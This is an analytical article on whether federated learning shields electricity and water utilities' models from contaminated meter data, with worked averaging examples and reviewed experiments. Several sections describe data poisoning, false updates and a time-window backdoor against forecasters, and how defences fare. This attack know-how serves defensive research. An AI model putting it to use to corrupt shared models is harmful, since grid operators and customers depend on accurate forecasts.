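# Federated learning as a defence for utility models trained on contaminated operational data

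## What is federated learning, and how does utility data become contaminated?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data from many separate participants without the raw records leaving their owners. Each participant trains a copy of the model on its own records and sends the result to a central server, which combines the results into a new shared model and sends it out for another round. Ordinary training gathers all the data in one place first (pooled training). A company can also train a model alone, using only its own data (local-only training).

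Electricity, gas and water companies are natural candidates for federated learning because their records are sensitive and scattered over many devices and firms. Those records are also often wrong, and a model trained on them learns the errors. Some researchers expect federated learning to help with this too. In *Data Poisoning*, a review of attacks on power-grid models, Agah, Mohammadi and colleagues (2024) write that it makes a model more secure because one contaminated participant has less effect, but that it also gives an attacker more places to get in.

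### What utilities train models for

Most of the research concerns electricity. In *Federated Learning for Smart Grid*, Zhang, Rath and colleagues (2024) sort the uses by where they fall between power station and customer. Power producers forecast solar and wind output. Network operators train models to locate and classify line faults, and to detect intruders who tamper with measurements. At the customer's end, the main uses are theft detection and load forecasting, or predicting how much electricity a household or district will draw. Agah and colleagues point out that overestimating load can lead to starting generators that nobody needs, while underestimating it can force the operator to cut customers off.

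Water companies use the same kind of record to find leaks. *Ngā ine atamai*, from Auckland's water company Watercare, describes meters that take a reading every thirty minutes and send the readings in once a day. An app then warns customers of possible leaks. In England, South East Water began rolling out around 900,000 smart meters in January 2026, with early leak detection among its stated purposes.

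### One round of federated averaging

The name and the standard procedure come from a group at Google. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2017), in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*, had mobile phones in mind, but nothing in the procedure depends on phones. One round goes like this:

1. The server picks a random fraction of the participants and sends them the current model.
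2. Each of them trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes, by gradient descent (small repeated changes to the model's parameters, each of which lowers the error on a batch of records).
3. Each sends its changed model back to the server. This is its update.
4. The server takes the mean of the returned models, weighted by how many records each participant holds, and that mean becomes the new shared model.

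In symbols, if participant $k$ holds $n_k$ records, the participants in the round hold $n$ records between them, and $w_{t+1}^{k}$ stands for the model that participant $k$ returns, then

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_{k} \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^{k}$$

Suppose a toy load model has a single parameter, the extra kilowatts a household draws for each degree of cold. Three companies with 1,000, 3,000 and 6,000 records return values of 0.10, 0.12 and 0.20. The new shared value is their average weighted by record count, 0.1 × 0.10 + 0.3 × 0.12 + 0.6 × 0.20 = 0.166. If bad data lead only the smallest company to return 1.0 instead, the shared value rises to 0.256. If only the largest company returns 1.0, it rises to 0.646.

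Every round starts with the server sending all participants the same model, because averaging neural networks that started from different parameters can produce a poor model. McMahan and colleagues showed this by training pairs of digit-recognition networks on 600 images each. The average performed badly when the two networks started from different random parameters, but when they started from the same ones, it did better on the full training set than either network alone. If every participant takes part and takes exactly one step on all its data, the weighted mean equals the model that one step of pooled training would have produced. Extra local passes break this equivalence but reduce the number of rounds needed, by a factor of 10 to 100 in the Google group's experiments.

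Saving rounds mattered because phones upload slowly. The other motive was privacy, since a server that never collects people's typing or photographs cannot leak them. Protection from bad data was not a motive. McMahan and colleagues list participants that "send corrupted updates" among the practical problems beyond the scope of their work. The security benefit they claim is that an intruder seeking the data can attack only the device, rather than the device and the cloud.

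Utilities have much the same reasons for using federated learning. *A Review of Community-Centric Power System Resilience* (2025) cites the EU's data protection regulation and the mandatory security standards for the North American grid, which together stop companies from freely exchanging customer and infrastructure data. *Federated Spatiotemporal Graph Learning for Passive Attack Detection in Smart Grids* (2025) also cites slow and intermittent network links and devices behind company firewalls. In that paper, privacy means only that the data stay where they are, with no added cryptography or noise.

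### Thousands of meters or a handful of companies

A participant can be a single meter or a whole company. *Synergies between Federated Foundation Models and Smart Power Grids* (2025) gives a utility or a substation as the typical case, while Zhang and colleagues also describe smart meters that train together. This choice affects how far one bad participant can shift the shared model. If contaminated data move a participant's returned model by $d$ from where clean data would have put it, then under the formula the shared model moves by $(n_k/n)\,d$ in that round. With equal amounts of data per participant, the factor is 0.01% among 10,000 meters, 2% among fifty companies and 20% among five. A large federation of meters also has the advantage that the server draws a random sample each round, so a given bad meter is left out of most rounds. Five companies would ordinarily all take part every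 time.

Research prototypes can have even fewer participants. *Towards Secure and Scalable Energy Theft Detection* (2026), which proposes federated theft detection for smart meters, divides its data equally among two or three participants, so one bad participant would carry half or a third of the weight.

The shares can be very uneven in real datasets. *The Building Data Genome Project 2* (Miller, Kathirgamanathan and colleagues, 2020) describes two years of hourly readings from 3,053 meters in 1,636 buildings at 19 sites in North America and Europe. If each meter were a participant, each would have about 0.03% of the weight. If each site were a participant instead, the largest would have 11% and the smallest, a London hospital with seven meters, would have 0.2%.

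Those sites also differ for legitimate reasons. A university in Orlando cools its buildings for much of the year, while the city of Ottawa heats its own. Such differences between honest participants are called heterogeneity, and they are normal in federated learning. McMahan and colleagues assume that no participant's data represent the whole. Heterogeneity also makes contamination harder to recognise, since an update can look unusual just because it comes from a cold place.

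### How the records go wrong

Contaminated data are training data that misstate what happened, for whatever reason. The most ordinary kind is measurement error. *The ASHRAE Great Energy Predictor III competition* (2020), which describes a contest to forecast energy use from part of the building data above, reports that the readings contained real measurement error, which the organisers expected to limit how accurate any entry could be. Sensor drift is measurement error that builds up gradually. A pressure gauge on a water main, for example, might read slightly higher each month as it ages. No single reading looks wrong, but a leak detector trained on these readings learns that the pressure is rising.

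Unit errors are a cruder form of contamination. Most sites in the building data reported electricity in kilowatts or kilowatt-hours, but the University of Central Florida used thousands of British thermal units and the city of Ottawa used megajoules. Miller and colleagues converted both. If they had treated the figures as kilowatt-hours, consumption would have come out about 3.4 times too high in Florida and 3.6 times too high in Ottawa. Their published conversion table also contains an error. It lists 0.264172 as the multiplier for converting gallons to litres, but that is the multiplier for converting litres to gallons. Using it as printed would reduce water readings to about a fourteenth of their true size.

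The same group ran into outliers so large that the usual remedy, discarding values far from the mean, did not work, because the outliers had dragged the mean along with them. They had to take logarithms first. (Federated averaging also takes a mean.)

Clock errors cause a meter to record energy use at the wrong time, even when the total is correct. Older Irish day/night meters use a timeclock to switch between two registers, and a faulty clock can record night use as day use. ESB Networks' *Traditional meter timeclock issues* describes how the network operator then re-estimates the customer's past consumption. If the operator has no usable reading from the new equipment within four months, it splits the total 62:38 between day and night, the average for such customers. It does not adjust the account if the correction would mean charging the customer more. The corrected records therefore mix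 measurements with estimates and keep the errors that favoured the customer.

Labels can be wrong as well as readings. A theft detector learns from past customers labelled as honest or as thieves, and a thief whom no inspector caught is labelled honest. In the theft study with two or three participants, one participant's 12,696 records include only 1,053 in the rarer class (presumably the thefts), so mislabelling a few hundred of them would remove a large share of that class while barely changing the larger one. Electricity theft therefore contaminates both the meter readings, which show too little consumption and distort load forecasts, and the labels used to train theft detectors.

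In false data injection, an attacker sends falsified measurements to the control centre. The attacker usually targets state estimation, the calculation operators use to work out the network's present condition from field readings, and aims to provoke a bad decision immediately. But control centres keep their measurements, so a model later trained on the archive will also learn from the falsified ones.

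Data poisoning is contamination that targets the model itself. The Australian government's factsheet for infrastructure operators, CISC's *Artificial Intelligence in Critical Infrastructure* (2025), defines it as outside manipulation of training data intended to make a model inaccurate or biased, and includes misleading user feedback as one route. Agah and colleagues describe the typical method as finding the small change to the data that most increases the model's error without triggering the alarms for bad readings. In one study they review, attackers altered past load figures, past temperatures or both, and the load forecast was vulnerable in every case, even with detectors running. Evasion is a different attack, in which the attacker leaves the training data alone and gives the trained model a false input, such as a temperature that is off by one degree.

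### Faults in one meter and faults in all of them

Theft or a broken timeclock corrupts one customer's record, and federated learning limits the damage because each participant has only a small share in the model. That doesn't help when a fault affects a great many participants at once.

RNZ's *Watercare to contact Auckland customers after 13,000 faulty meters spark billing chaos* (2025) reports that a third of the 40,000 meters Watercare had bought from one manufacturer were faulty. Meters stopped transmitting, customers received bills for zero water, and a return to manual reading led to large catch-up bills. Two weeks later, RNZ (2025) put the number of faulty meters at up to 16,000. A demand model trained on the billing record would have learned that thousands of households stop using water and later use several months' worth at once. If those 40,000 meters had formed a federation, up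 to two in five participants would have been faulty.

In Ireland, the fault was in central software. On 6 March 2026, ESB Networks, which runs the electricity distribution network and passes meter readings to the suppliers that bill customers, upgraded an internal system. According to its *Update on Smart Meter Data Issue* (2026), the upgrade caused errors in processing some customers' readings, and inflated figures went to all suppliers. RTÉ's *ESB Networks apologises over incorrect smart meter readings* reports that one man's daily cost rose from €1.83 to €738 overnight. The Irish Times' *ESB Networks apologises for smart meter glitch* (2026) describes a woman who used 9 kWh in a day but whose erroneous reading would have cost her €5,000. ESB Networks fixed the software on 9 March but was still correcting the last of the data two weeks after the upgrade.

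ESB Networks stressed in a later statement, *Affected smart meter readings have been remediated*, that the meters had worked properly throughout. This matters when choosing the participants in a federation. If the suppliers had been the participants, all of them would have received false figures from the same source in the same week, so none would necessarily have stood out. The error would never have reached the model if each meter had been a participant and had trained on the readings it had stored itself. Training on the meters would not protect the model from a bad firmware release, however, because the fault would then be in thousands of participants at once.

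### Deliberate attacks, and the record so far

Someone who poisons data still follows the training procedure afterwards. A participant can also ignore its data and make up the update it returns. This is called a false update, or "model poisoning" in some of the literature. The most general assumption is a Byzantine participant, which may send anything and may coordinate with others. Zhang and colleagues list reversed gradients, added noise and random parameters among the possibilities, and note that many defences work only if fewer than half of the participants are Byzantine. Attackers can use either poisoned data or false updates to plant a backdoor, which makes the model misbehave only when a chosen condition occurs. For example, a theft detector with a backdoor might catch thieves as usual but clear any household whose readings contain a particular pattern.

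There appears to be no confirmed public case of anyone deliberately poisoning a utility's training data. The poisonings that Agah and colleagues review were all done in research studies. Attackers do reach utilities, however. WaterWorld's *Cyberattacks targeting U.S. water systems prompt renewed focus on utility cybersecurity* covers a two-day campaign in late July 2026 against more than 30 water systems in Minnesota, which temporarily shut down one town's well and treatment plant. CERT Polska's *Energy Sector Incident Report* describes an attack in December 2025 that cut at least 30 Polish wind and solar farms off from their network operators. Those attackers disrupted control and communication equipment, where damage is immediately visible.

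The absence of known cases is weak evidence that nobody has tried to poison a utility's model. A poisoned forecasting model looks much like a mediocre one, and a company would check for poisoning only if it already suspected its own archived data. Agah and colleagues found that researchers have studied poisoning of grid models far less than evasion, and attribute this to a common assumption that training is secure.

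## Does keeping the data apart limit the damage by itself?

The usual argument for federated learning as protection is that it dilutes contamination: a contaminated participant is one of many, so little of its error should survive averaging with the others. Agah and colleagues make this argument in one sentence about load forecasting and do not test it. Manzoor, Shabiar and colleagues (2024) claim more broadly in *Rethinking Federated Learning* that dispersing data can reduce the impact of attacks on energy companies. Their examples are the 2021 ransomware attack on Colonial Pipeline, an American fuel pipeline operator, and intrusions at India's load dispatch centres. Those were break-ins at central systems, which is a different problem from bad training data.

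Other researchers think federated learning is at greater risk of poisoning than centralised learning. *A Survey on Federated Learning Poisoning Attacks and Defenses* (2023) says this is because participants cannot see each other's data or local training. *Security and Privacy Issues of Federated Learning* (2023) adds that in a large group, at least one participant is quite likely to contribute poisoned data. That is true, but it does not refute dilution. Suppose each participant independently has a 1% chance of holding contaminated data. The chance that at least one does is about 10% with ten participants and 63% with a hundred. But each participant has a tenth as much weight in the larger group, so the expected contaminated share is 1% in both cases. A larger federation mainly makes the actual share more predictable. With ten participants, it is usually zero and occasionally 10% or more.

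The main problem with the dilution argument is that it also applies to pooled data, where a contaminated company's records would have been a few among many too.

### One step of training, pooled and federated

Write $\ell_i(w)$ for the error that a model with parameters $w$ makes on record $i$. Pooled training tries to minimise the average error over all $n$ records. Sorting the records by owner does not change that average:

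$$f(w) = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i(w) = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n} F_k(w)$$

Here $F_k$ is the average error on participant $k$'s own $n_k$ records. Let $g_k$ be the gradient of $F_k$ at the current model $w_t$. The gradient of a sum is the sum of the gradients, so one pooled step of size $\eta$ gives

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

In a federated round with a single local step, participant $k$ returns $w_t - \eta g_k$. The server takes the weighted mean:

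$$\sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\,(w_t - \eta g_k) = w_t - \eta \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, g_k$$

The two results are the same because the weights add up to 1. McMahan and colleagues derived federated averaging from this identity by letting each participant repeat the local step before the server averages. *Comparative assessment of federated and centralized machine learning* (2022) gives the same equivalence for participants that each take one step on all their data. *Decentralized SGD and Average-direction SAM are Asymptotically Equivalent* (2023) gives it for distributed training in general, provided there is one local step and the server selects every participant.

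Now let $B$ be the set of contaminated records. Their contribution to the step is

$$-\frac{\eta}{n}\sum_{i \in B} \nabla \ell_i(w_t)$$

whether the records sit in one archive or in ten. The division by $n$ is the dilution, and pooled training does it too. Since both methods start from the same model and take the same step, they also have the same model after the second round, and after the hundredth. Under these conditions, keeping the data apart gives no protection at all compared with pooling.

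*Enabling Privacy-Preserving Cyber Threat Detection with Federated Learning* (2024) found that poisoning all the data of up to 5% of participants reduced accuracy by less than 0.2%. This is good evidence that the model tolerates a little bad data, but it doesn't show that keeping the data apart helped, since pooled training on the same records would probably tolerate them about as well.

### Ten utilities and one wrong value

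Suppose ten utilities jointly estimate a single number, a normalised load whose true value is 1.0. Nine hold records that all read 1.0, while the tenth has a fault that makes all its records read 2.0. The model is the number $w$, and its error on a record $x$ is $\tfrac{1}{2}(w-x)^2$, so the gradient is $w-x$.

Training starts at $w=0$ with a step size of 0.5, and each utility has the same amount of data. Nine utilities return 0.5 and the tenth returns 1.0, so the shared value is 0.55. A step on the pooled data gives the same result, 0 + 0.5 × 1.1 = 0.55. Both methods reach 0.825 in the next round and eventually converge to 1.1, the mean of all the records.

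If the contaminated utility is large and holds half of all the records, both methods arrive at 1.5. The server could instead give each utility the same weight however much data it has, and then the answer is 1.1 again. Equal weights do harm when the contaminated utility is small, though:

| Share of all records held by the contaminated utility | Pooled training | Federated, weighted by records | Federated, equal weight per utility |
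| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1% | 1.01 | 1.01 | 1.10 |
| 10% | 1.10 | 1.10 | 1.10 |
| 50% | 1.50 | 1.50 | 1.10 |

Real models have many more parameters than this example, but they are trained in a similar way. El-Mhamdi, Farhadkhani and colleagues (2022) point out in *On the Impossible Safety of Large AI Models* that gradient training repeatedly averages vectors from different data providers. Least-squares estimation of a single value, as in the example, is the simplest case.

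Federation dilutes contamination compared with local-only training. If the ten utilities each trained alone, nine would get 1.0 and the tenth would get 2.0. In a federation with equal data, they all get 1.1. The faulty utility's error falls from 1.0 to 0.1, while the other nine take on an error of 0.1. Sievers, Kumbhani and colleagues (2026), in *Towards secure federated learning for energy forecasting under adversarial attacks*, describe this spread as a weakness, since one compromised building's parameters reach every other building through the shared model. A utility with plenty of clean data may therefore do better by staying out of the federation.

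### Several local steps per round

Practical federations take several local steps per round to reduce the number of rounds, so the equality is only approximate. *FedOBP* (2026) still treats a round as roughly one step on everybody's data. But between averages, each participant's model drifts towards the one that best fits its own data, and this drift can increase or reduce the effect of contamination.

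It increases the effect when a contaminated participant takes more steps than the others. In the standard algorithm, the number of local steps is proportional to the number of records, because each step uses one batch. Take the case where the faulty utility holds half the data, nine times as much as each of the others. Let the small utilities take one step per round and the faulty one nine, with a step size of 0.1. Each round, a small utility moves 10% of the way from the shared value to its own, and the faulty one moves 61% of the way. The shared value settles where the two pulls balance:

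$$0.5 \times 0.10 \times (w - 1) = 0.5 \times 0.61 \times (2 - w)$$

This gives $w \approx 1.86$, compared with 1.5 for pooled training. The large utility's data count twice, once in its weight and once in its number of steps. If all ten utilities took the same number of steps, $w$ would return to 1.5.

The best evidence that local training can also help comes from Sabella, Boldrini and colleagues (2025), in *The Built-In Robustness of Decentralized Federated Averaging to Bad Data*. They trained a network to recognise handwritten digits from 60,000 images divided among 50 participants. Each participant made up to five passes over its own data per round, and models were weighted by number of records when averaged. The researchers altered 90% of the nines to look like fours but kept the label "nine". They either gave all the altered images to one participant or spread them over 45 of the 50,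 and compared both arrangements with pooled training on the same images. The scores below are F1, which combines missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Training | F1 for fours | F1 for nines |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Pooled, clean data | 0.991 | 0.980 |
| Pooled, altered nines | 0.837 | 0.831 |
| Federated, altered nines at one participant | 0.952 | 0.929 |
| Federated, altered nines at 45 participants | 0.666 | 0.790 |

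Federation removed most of the damage when one participant held all the altered images, but made it considerably worse when many participants held some. Sabella and colleagues attribute the reduction to averaging, which keeps any one participant from dominating. Averaging can't be the full explanation, because if each participant took only one local step between averages, the result would match pooled training no matter who held the altered images.

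The local passes are the more likely cause. When one participant holds all the altered images, it has roughly 11% of the weight. The other 49 hold about a dozen genuine nines each, but they train on them repeatedly without any altered images, so the models they return can recognise a nine. In the pooled dataset, altered images outnumber those same genuine nines nine to one at every training step. When the altered images are spread out, 45 participants have no genuine nines to train on, and they hold about 90% of the weight.

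An older experiment supports the same conclusion. *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens* (2018) added 1,000 mislabelled copies of one image to the data of one of ten participants, and the shared model still did not learn the wrong label. Once a participant's local model has fitted its bad records, further copies of them have little effect.

These are image classifiers, and Sabella and colleagues took the scores from each method's best round, which a utility could identify only if it had clean test data. They say the result doesn't establish that decentralised learning is more robust in general. For utilities, the pattern would favour federation when a single company has mislabelled its theft cases, and count against it when a shared billing system has corrupted the labels at most companies. *On Convergence of Federated Averaging Langevin Dynamics* (2021) cites a proof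 that extra local training steps slow convergence when participants' data differ, and slow it more when the differences are larger.

### When only some participants take part

Suppose the server draws three of the ten utilities at random each round, all ten have equal data, and each one drawn trains until it reaches its own value. The faulty utility is missing from 70% of rounds, and the result in those rounds is 1.0. In the other 30% it has a third of the weight, and the result is 1.33. The average over rounds is still 1.1, but a company uses the model from a single round, so the damage depends partly on when training stops.

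If the faulty utility holds half of all the records, the shared value jumps to 1.82 in the rounds it joins, because its nine parts of data are averaged with only two parts from the others. *A Unified Linear Speedup Analysis of Federated Averaging and Nesterov FedAvg* (2020) describes two ways of sampling participants that keep the average weights correct. The server can draw participants with probabilities proportional to their data and weight them equally, or draw them uniformly and scale each one's contribution by its share of all the data. Both methods restore the contaminated utility's average influence to its level in pooled training.

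### What equal weights cost

In the ten-utility table, only equal weights held a large contaminated participant down to 1.1. Sievers and colleagues use equal weights in their building forecasts, while Manzoor and colleagues weight by number of records. Sievers and colleagues call their equal-weight mean "federated averaging", but McMahan and colleagues use the same term for the record-weighted mean, so readers cannot tell from the term alone how much influence a large participant has.

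The cost is that the model makes poorer use of clean data. El-Mhamdi and colleagues note that the variance of a mean over $m$ records is $\sigma^2/m$, where $\sigma^2$ is the variance of one record, so an update from a small dataset is noisier than one from a large dataset. Weighting by records takes account of this and equal weights do not. Say nine utilities have 100 records each and the tenth has 900, all clean and all measuring the same quantity with the same random error. Weighting by records gives a variance of $\sigma^2/1800$. Equal weights give

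$$\frac{\sigma^2}{10^2}\left(\frac{9}{100} + \frac{1}{900}\right) \approx \frac{\sigma^2}{1098}$$

The federation has 1,800 records but achieves only the accuracy expected from about 1,100. The loss is smaller when the utilities differ, because the 900 records then describe one company's customers very precisely but provide little information about anyone else's.

Equal weights also magnify faults in small datasets. In the building data of Miller and colleagues, weighting the 19 sites equally would raise the London hospital's share from 0.2% to 5.3%. A fault in its seven meters would then matter as much as one in the more than 300 meters at the largest site.

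Equal weighting gives more influence to anyone who can register more than once. If the contaminated utility in the example enters nine extra participants with the same false data, ten of the nineteen participants supply false data and the shared value is 1.53. Manzoor and colleagues list such fake identities among the known attacks. Weighting by records removes the advantage of splitting one dataset into ten, but it relies on each participant to report its number of records truthfully. A utility with a tenth of the data could claim nine times as many records as it has and move the result to 1.5. Licensed network companies would find it hard to register under fake identities, but fake meters or home energy apps are more plausible.

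A trainer that pools the data can also weight the utilities equally. Giving each record of utility $k$ the weight $1/(10\,n_k)$ produces the same result, 1.1. Limiting a utility's influence requires knowing which records came from it, but the records can still be pooled.

### What separation does change

Unlike pooling, federated learning creates no central archive that an intruder could tamper with. An intruder who could rewrite the pooled records of all ten utilities could set the estimate to 2.0 or anything else, while an intruder at one utility with a tenth of the data gets 1.1. *Data Poisoning Attacks Against Federated Learning Systems* (2020) adds that a malicious participant sees only its own data, so it cannot design an attack by studying the whole training set. But the server is still a central target, because whoever controls it can change the shared model directly.

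Federation also makes it natural to track contributions by participant. If the server has access to individual updates, it can cap any one company's weight, record what each company sent and exclude a company if problems emerge later. El-Mhamdi and colleagues observe that pooled data can usually be traced to its providers too. But people lose those labels when they merge and clean archives, whereas a federation must identify its participants to run.

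In exchange, the server can no longer look at the records. *Defense Strategies Toward Model Poisoning Attacks in Federated Learning* (2022) lists this among the reasons why bad updates are hard to detect, and notes that federated averaging treats them like any other update. For ordinary faults, losing access to the records may be the biggest drawback. An engineer with the pooled records of the ten utilities would see one set of readings at twice the level of the others, ask why, and leave them out until someone had an answer. The estimate would then be 1.0, better than any entry in the table. The faulty utility would struggle to notice the problem itself, because all its readings agree with each other. For example, Ottawa's energy readings in megajoules would look consistent to anyone who had only Ottawa's data.

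The server can try to filter the updates instead, for example by taking a median. But participants can send updates that did not come from any data, which suppliers of data to a pool cannot do. El-Mhamdi and colleagues explain that any poisoned dataset can be turned into an equivalent false update by computing its gradients. The converse, that any false update has an equivalent poisoned dataset, has been proved only under restrictive assumptions, which cover linear and logistic regression.

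Peng, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Mean Aggregator is More Robust than Robust Aggregators under Label Poisoning Attacks*, show how the limit on damage from wrong labels depends on participants following the procedure. If wrong labels can move a participant's gradient by at most some distance $A$ from the correct overall gradient, a plain mean with equal weights moves by at most $A$ times the share of such participants. They prove that this limit on $A$ exists for a simple classifier, and argue from experiments that it also holds for neural networks. There is no such limit if a participant can send any update it likes. In the ten-utility example, a participant that returns 11 as its update moves the plain mean to 2.0, whereas a record showing eleven times the normal load would fail the most basic range check in a pooled archive.

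## What have experiments on utility data measured?

Most experiments on utility data compare federated models trained on contaminated records with federated models trained on clean ones. This shows how much harm the contamination does, but not whether federated learning reduces it. A 20% rise in error, for example, can't be interpreted as evidence for or against federated learning without measuring the rise under pooled training too. A direct test would train one pooled and one federated model on the same contaminated records and compare their errors.

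Researchers began measuring this harm only recently. In a three-page conference paper, *On the Performance Impact of Poisoning Attacks on Load Forecasting*, Qureshi, Kim and colleagues (2021) ran two poisoning attacks on a federated load forecaster. Most research on such attacks then dealt with image recognition. They published a second study in 2022. According to Sievers and colleagues, it showed that simple manipulations such as adding noise or flipping signs could reduce accuracy substantially, and that a clustering-based defence made the forecasts much more robust.

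### One poisoned home in every pair

The most detailed measurements come from Sievers and colleagues. They used half-hourly readings from 20 homes in a dataset that the network company Ausgrid recorded in New South Wales, Australia, between 2010 and 2013. The models forecast each home's load, solar output and net demand (load minus solar). The researchers trained them across randomly chosen pairs of homes, with poisoned data in one home of each pair. Training ran for three rounds, with up to 50 passes over the local data, and further rounds brought no improvement.

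The poisoning added a disturbance to every past energy reading the model used as input. In one version, the disturbance was random noise. In the other, a small neural network learned which disturbances most increased the error of a stand-in forecaster, which the attacker had trained on clean data. The table gives the RMSE for the untouched homes at the strongest setting, where a disturbance could reach 0.9 on the scale of the normalised readings.

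| Forecast | Clean federation | Random noise | Learned noise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Load | 0.115 | 0.139 (+20%) | 0.169 (+46%) |
| Solar output | 0.067 | 0.095 (+41%) | 0.157 (+131%) |
| Net demand | 0.103 | 0.131 (+27%) | 0.131 (+27%) |

Sievers and colleagues suggest that random disturbances partly cancel out when the server averages, while learned ones push the model in a consistent direction. They also suggest that solar forecasts worsen most because solar output follows much the same pattern in every home, so a disturbance that misleads one home's model also misleads the others. Random disturbances are also limited as an attack because the values to be forecast stay correct in the paper's formulas, so noisy inputs from a home probably train the model mainly to rely less on recent readings.

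These disturbances are large enough that ordinary checks on meter data would probably catch many of the affected readings. Uniform noise between −0.9 and 0.9 has a typical size (root mean square) of 0.52, more than four times the clean load forecast's error, if both are on the same scale. At a third of that strength, random noise raised the load error by 4% and the solar error by 10%, while learned noise raised them by 20% and 41%. The results for random noise are the better guide to the effect of a noisy sensor, because ordinary faults are not optimised to mislead a forecaster. Neither kind of noise represents a systematic fault, such as readings in the wrong unit.

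The exact percentages are uncertain. For net demand, learned noise raised the error by 25% at the weakest setting and 49% at the middle one, but only 27% at the strongest. A stronger attack should not do so much less damage, which suggests that results vary considerably from run to run. The paper's standard deviations describe differences between homes, so they don't show how large the variation between runs is.

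The choice of model also affected the error. The table averages the results of two neural networks, a plain one and a "mixture of experts", which combines several small networks and learns how much weight to give each. Under the strongest learned noise, the load error rose by 62% with the plain network and 38% with the mixture, while the solar error rose by 152% and 109%. A company that pools its data could use the mixture too, so this benefit does not depend on federation.

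Sievers and colleagues chose pairs as a stress test. One participant in each pair was malicious, so pooling the two homes' records would have mixed good and bad data in the same proportion. The paper shows that one malicious participant can badly damage a very small federation. It reports neither a pooled model nor a local-only one, so it doesn't show whether the same data would have done less damage in a single archive.

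### An attack limited to two hours a day

In a second experiment, Sievers and colleagues disturbed only the readings between 10:30 and 12:30, to plant a backdoor that would spoil forecasts for only those hours. Learned noise raised the untouched homes' error in that window by 48% for solar, 26% for net demand and 9% for load. Random noise raised it by 18%, 24% and 14%, so it was slightly more harmful for load. When the paper returns to the same attack to test defences, it reports a rise of 45% for solar instead of 48%, another sign of variation between runs.

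For load and net demand, the error outside the window rose by 5% or less, so a company that looked only at average accuracy might miss the attack. The solar attack was much easier to notice, raising errors in the other hours by 17% with random noise and 25% with learned noise. The trigger occurs at the same time every day, so anyone who plotted forecast error by hour would see it. Sievers and colleagues note that an attacker could instead choose holidays, extreme weather or hours when the grid is congested, which would be rarer and more damaging.

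### Larger groups and weighted averaging

Sievers and colleagues then tested three defences, separately and together. The first enlarged the groups from two homes to five. The second gave less weight to participants whose models made large errors on validation data (records set aside for checking). The third was local retraining, in which each untouched home trains the finished shared model further on its own data. The table shows the change in the untouched homes' error under the strongest poisoning, compared with clean pairs.

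| Defence | Load, random | Load, learned | Solar, random | Solar, learned |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None | +20% | +46% | +41% | +131% |
| Groups of five | +3% | +1% | +19% | +35% |
| Validation-weighted averaging | +17% | +4% | +17% | +2% |
| Local retraining | −11% | −11% | −1% | −2% |
| All three | −17% | −17% | +2% | +1% |

The improvement from groups of two to groups of five may not be due to dilution alone, because the larger groups also contain less contamination. With one poisoned home per group, the share of poisoned homes falls from a half to a fifth, and the total from ten to four. Pooled training would benefit from that reduction too. The set of untouched homes being compared also changes, growing from ten to sixteen. Some of the improvement may also come from training on more homes' data, and the paper gives no result for clean groups of five that would help show how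 much.

*Federated Learning in Adversarial Environments* (Huang, Otal and Canbaz, 2024) reports a small experiment on intrusion detection, with a Raspberry Pi as the server and up to five small Nvidia computers as participants. The model sorted network traffic into eleven classes, one harmless and ten for attacks on DNP3, a protocol industrial control systems use to communicate. One participant had wrong labels on 70% of its records in six of the classes. The clean shared model reached about 70% accuracy, and the poisoned one levelled off slightly lower. The participants with correct labels did better when there were four or five participants in total than when there were three.

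Huang and colleagues attribute this to the extra honest participants diluting the bad updates. But they split the same 7,326 records among the participants, however many there were, so adding honest participants also reduced the fraction of the data that was poisoned. If the classes and the participants' shares were equal in size, about 13% of all training labels were wrong with three participants and 8% with five. They did not train a model on the pooled data for comparison.

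Validation-weighted averaging worked well against learned noise but poorly against random noise, which Sievers and colleagues attribute to random disturbances being hard to identify. Against the two-hour attack, it helped substantially only for solar with learned noise, where it cut the rise in error from 45% to 10%. Elsewhere it helped little or not at all, and for net demand under random noise, the error in the window rose more with the defence (28%) than without it (22%). The results were probably weak because the attack affects only four of the day's 48 half-hours, so the poisoned home's average validation error hardly changes. Learned noise in the solar data did the most damage outside the window, which probably made it easier to detect.

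This defence also depends on who measures the validation loss. Sievers and colleagues describe it as using a trusted validation set, but their experimental setup scales contributions by "local validation loss". If each home measures its own loss, a dishonest participant can report a falsely low one. A home with a faulty meter may also report a low loss without intending to deceive, because its validation data contain the same fault as its training data.

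### How local training repairs the damage

Local retraining was the most effective single defence in the Australian experiment. The shared models had very different load errors, 0.139 after random noise and 0.169 after learned noise, but retraining reduced them to 0.102 and 0.103. The solar error after retraining was 0.067 for both attacks. The retrained model therefore depended almost entirely on the home's own data.

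It also beat the clean shared model, by 11% for load and 13% for net demand, so these homes may not have needed a federation. If a home could reach 0.102 by training alone from the start, staying out would have protected it just as well. A local-only baseline could have settled this, but Sievers and colleagues do not report one. They also do not report how a clean shared model performs after retraining, which would show how much damage remains after retraining a poisoned one.

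There is some evidence that sharing still helped. Load error was 6% to 7% lower with all three defences together than with retraining alone, possibly because homes learned from larger groups. But the two errors being compared are again averages over different sets of homes, and for solar the combination did slightly worse than retraining alone. Retraining also helps only participants whose own data are sound, because a utility with faulty meters would train the fault back into its model.

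Manzoor and colleagues studied a related effect during training, with false updates instead of contaminated data. They divided one series of hourly loads, ranging from 7,263 to 21,349 MW, among ten participants. The average forecast error (MAPE) of the clean federation was 1.4%. One participant then sent back updates with the signs of some of its model's parameters reversed, and the error rose to 92.2%. The team next varied how many passes each participant made over its own data per round, while keeping the total number of passes at about 1,000:

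| Local passes per round | Rounds | Average error under attack |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 1,000 | 92.3% |
| 2 | 500 | 68.1% |
| 5 | 200 | 22.5% |
| 10 | 100 | 4.3% |

Manzoor and colleagues offer two explanations. The attacker can send one false update per round, so with a tenth as many rounds it has a tenth as many chances. The honest participants also train on good data for longer between false updates, which gradually undoes the damage. Because the number of rounds falls whenever the number of passes rises, the table alone cannot show how much each effect contributes.

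The paper's first attack, which gave the error of 92.2%, apparently used 100 rounds with two local passes each. The run in the last row of the table also had 100 rounds, and therefore the same number of false updates, but its error was only 4.3%. The run with 500 rounds and two passes had five times as many false updates as the first attack, yet its error was lower, at 68.1%. Fewer exposures to the attacker therefore explain little of the improvement. The amount of honest training matters much more, especially the amount between one false update and the next.

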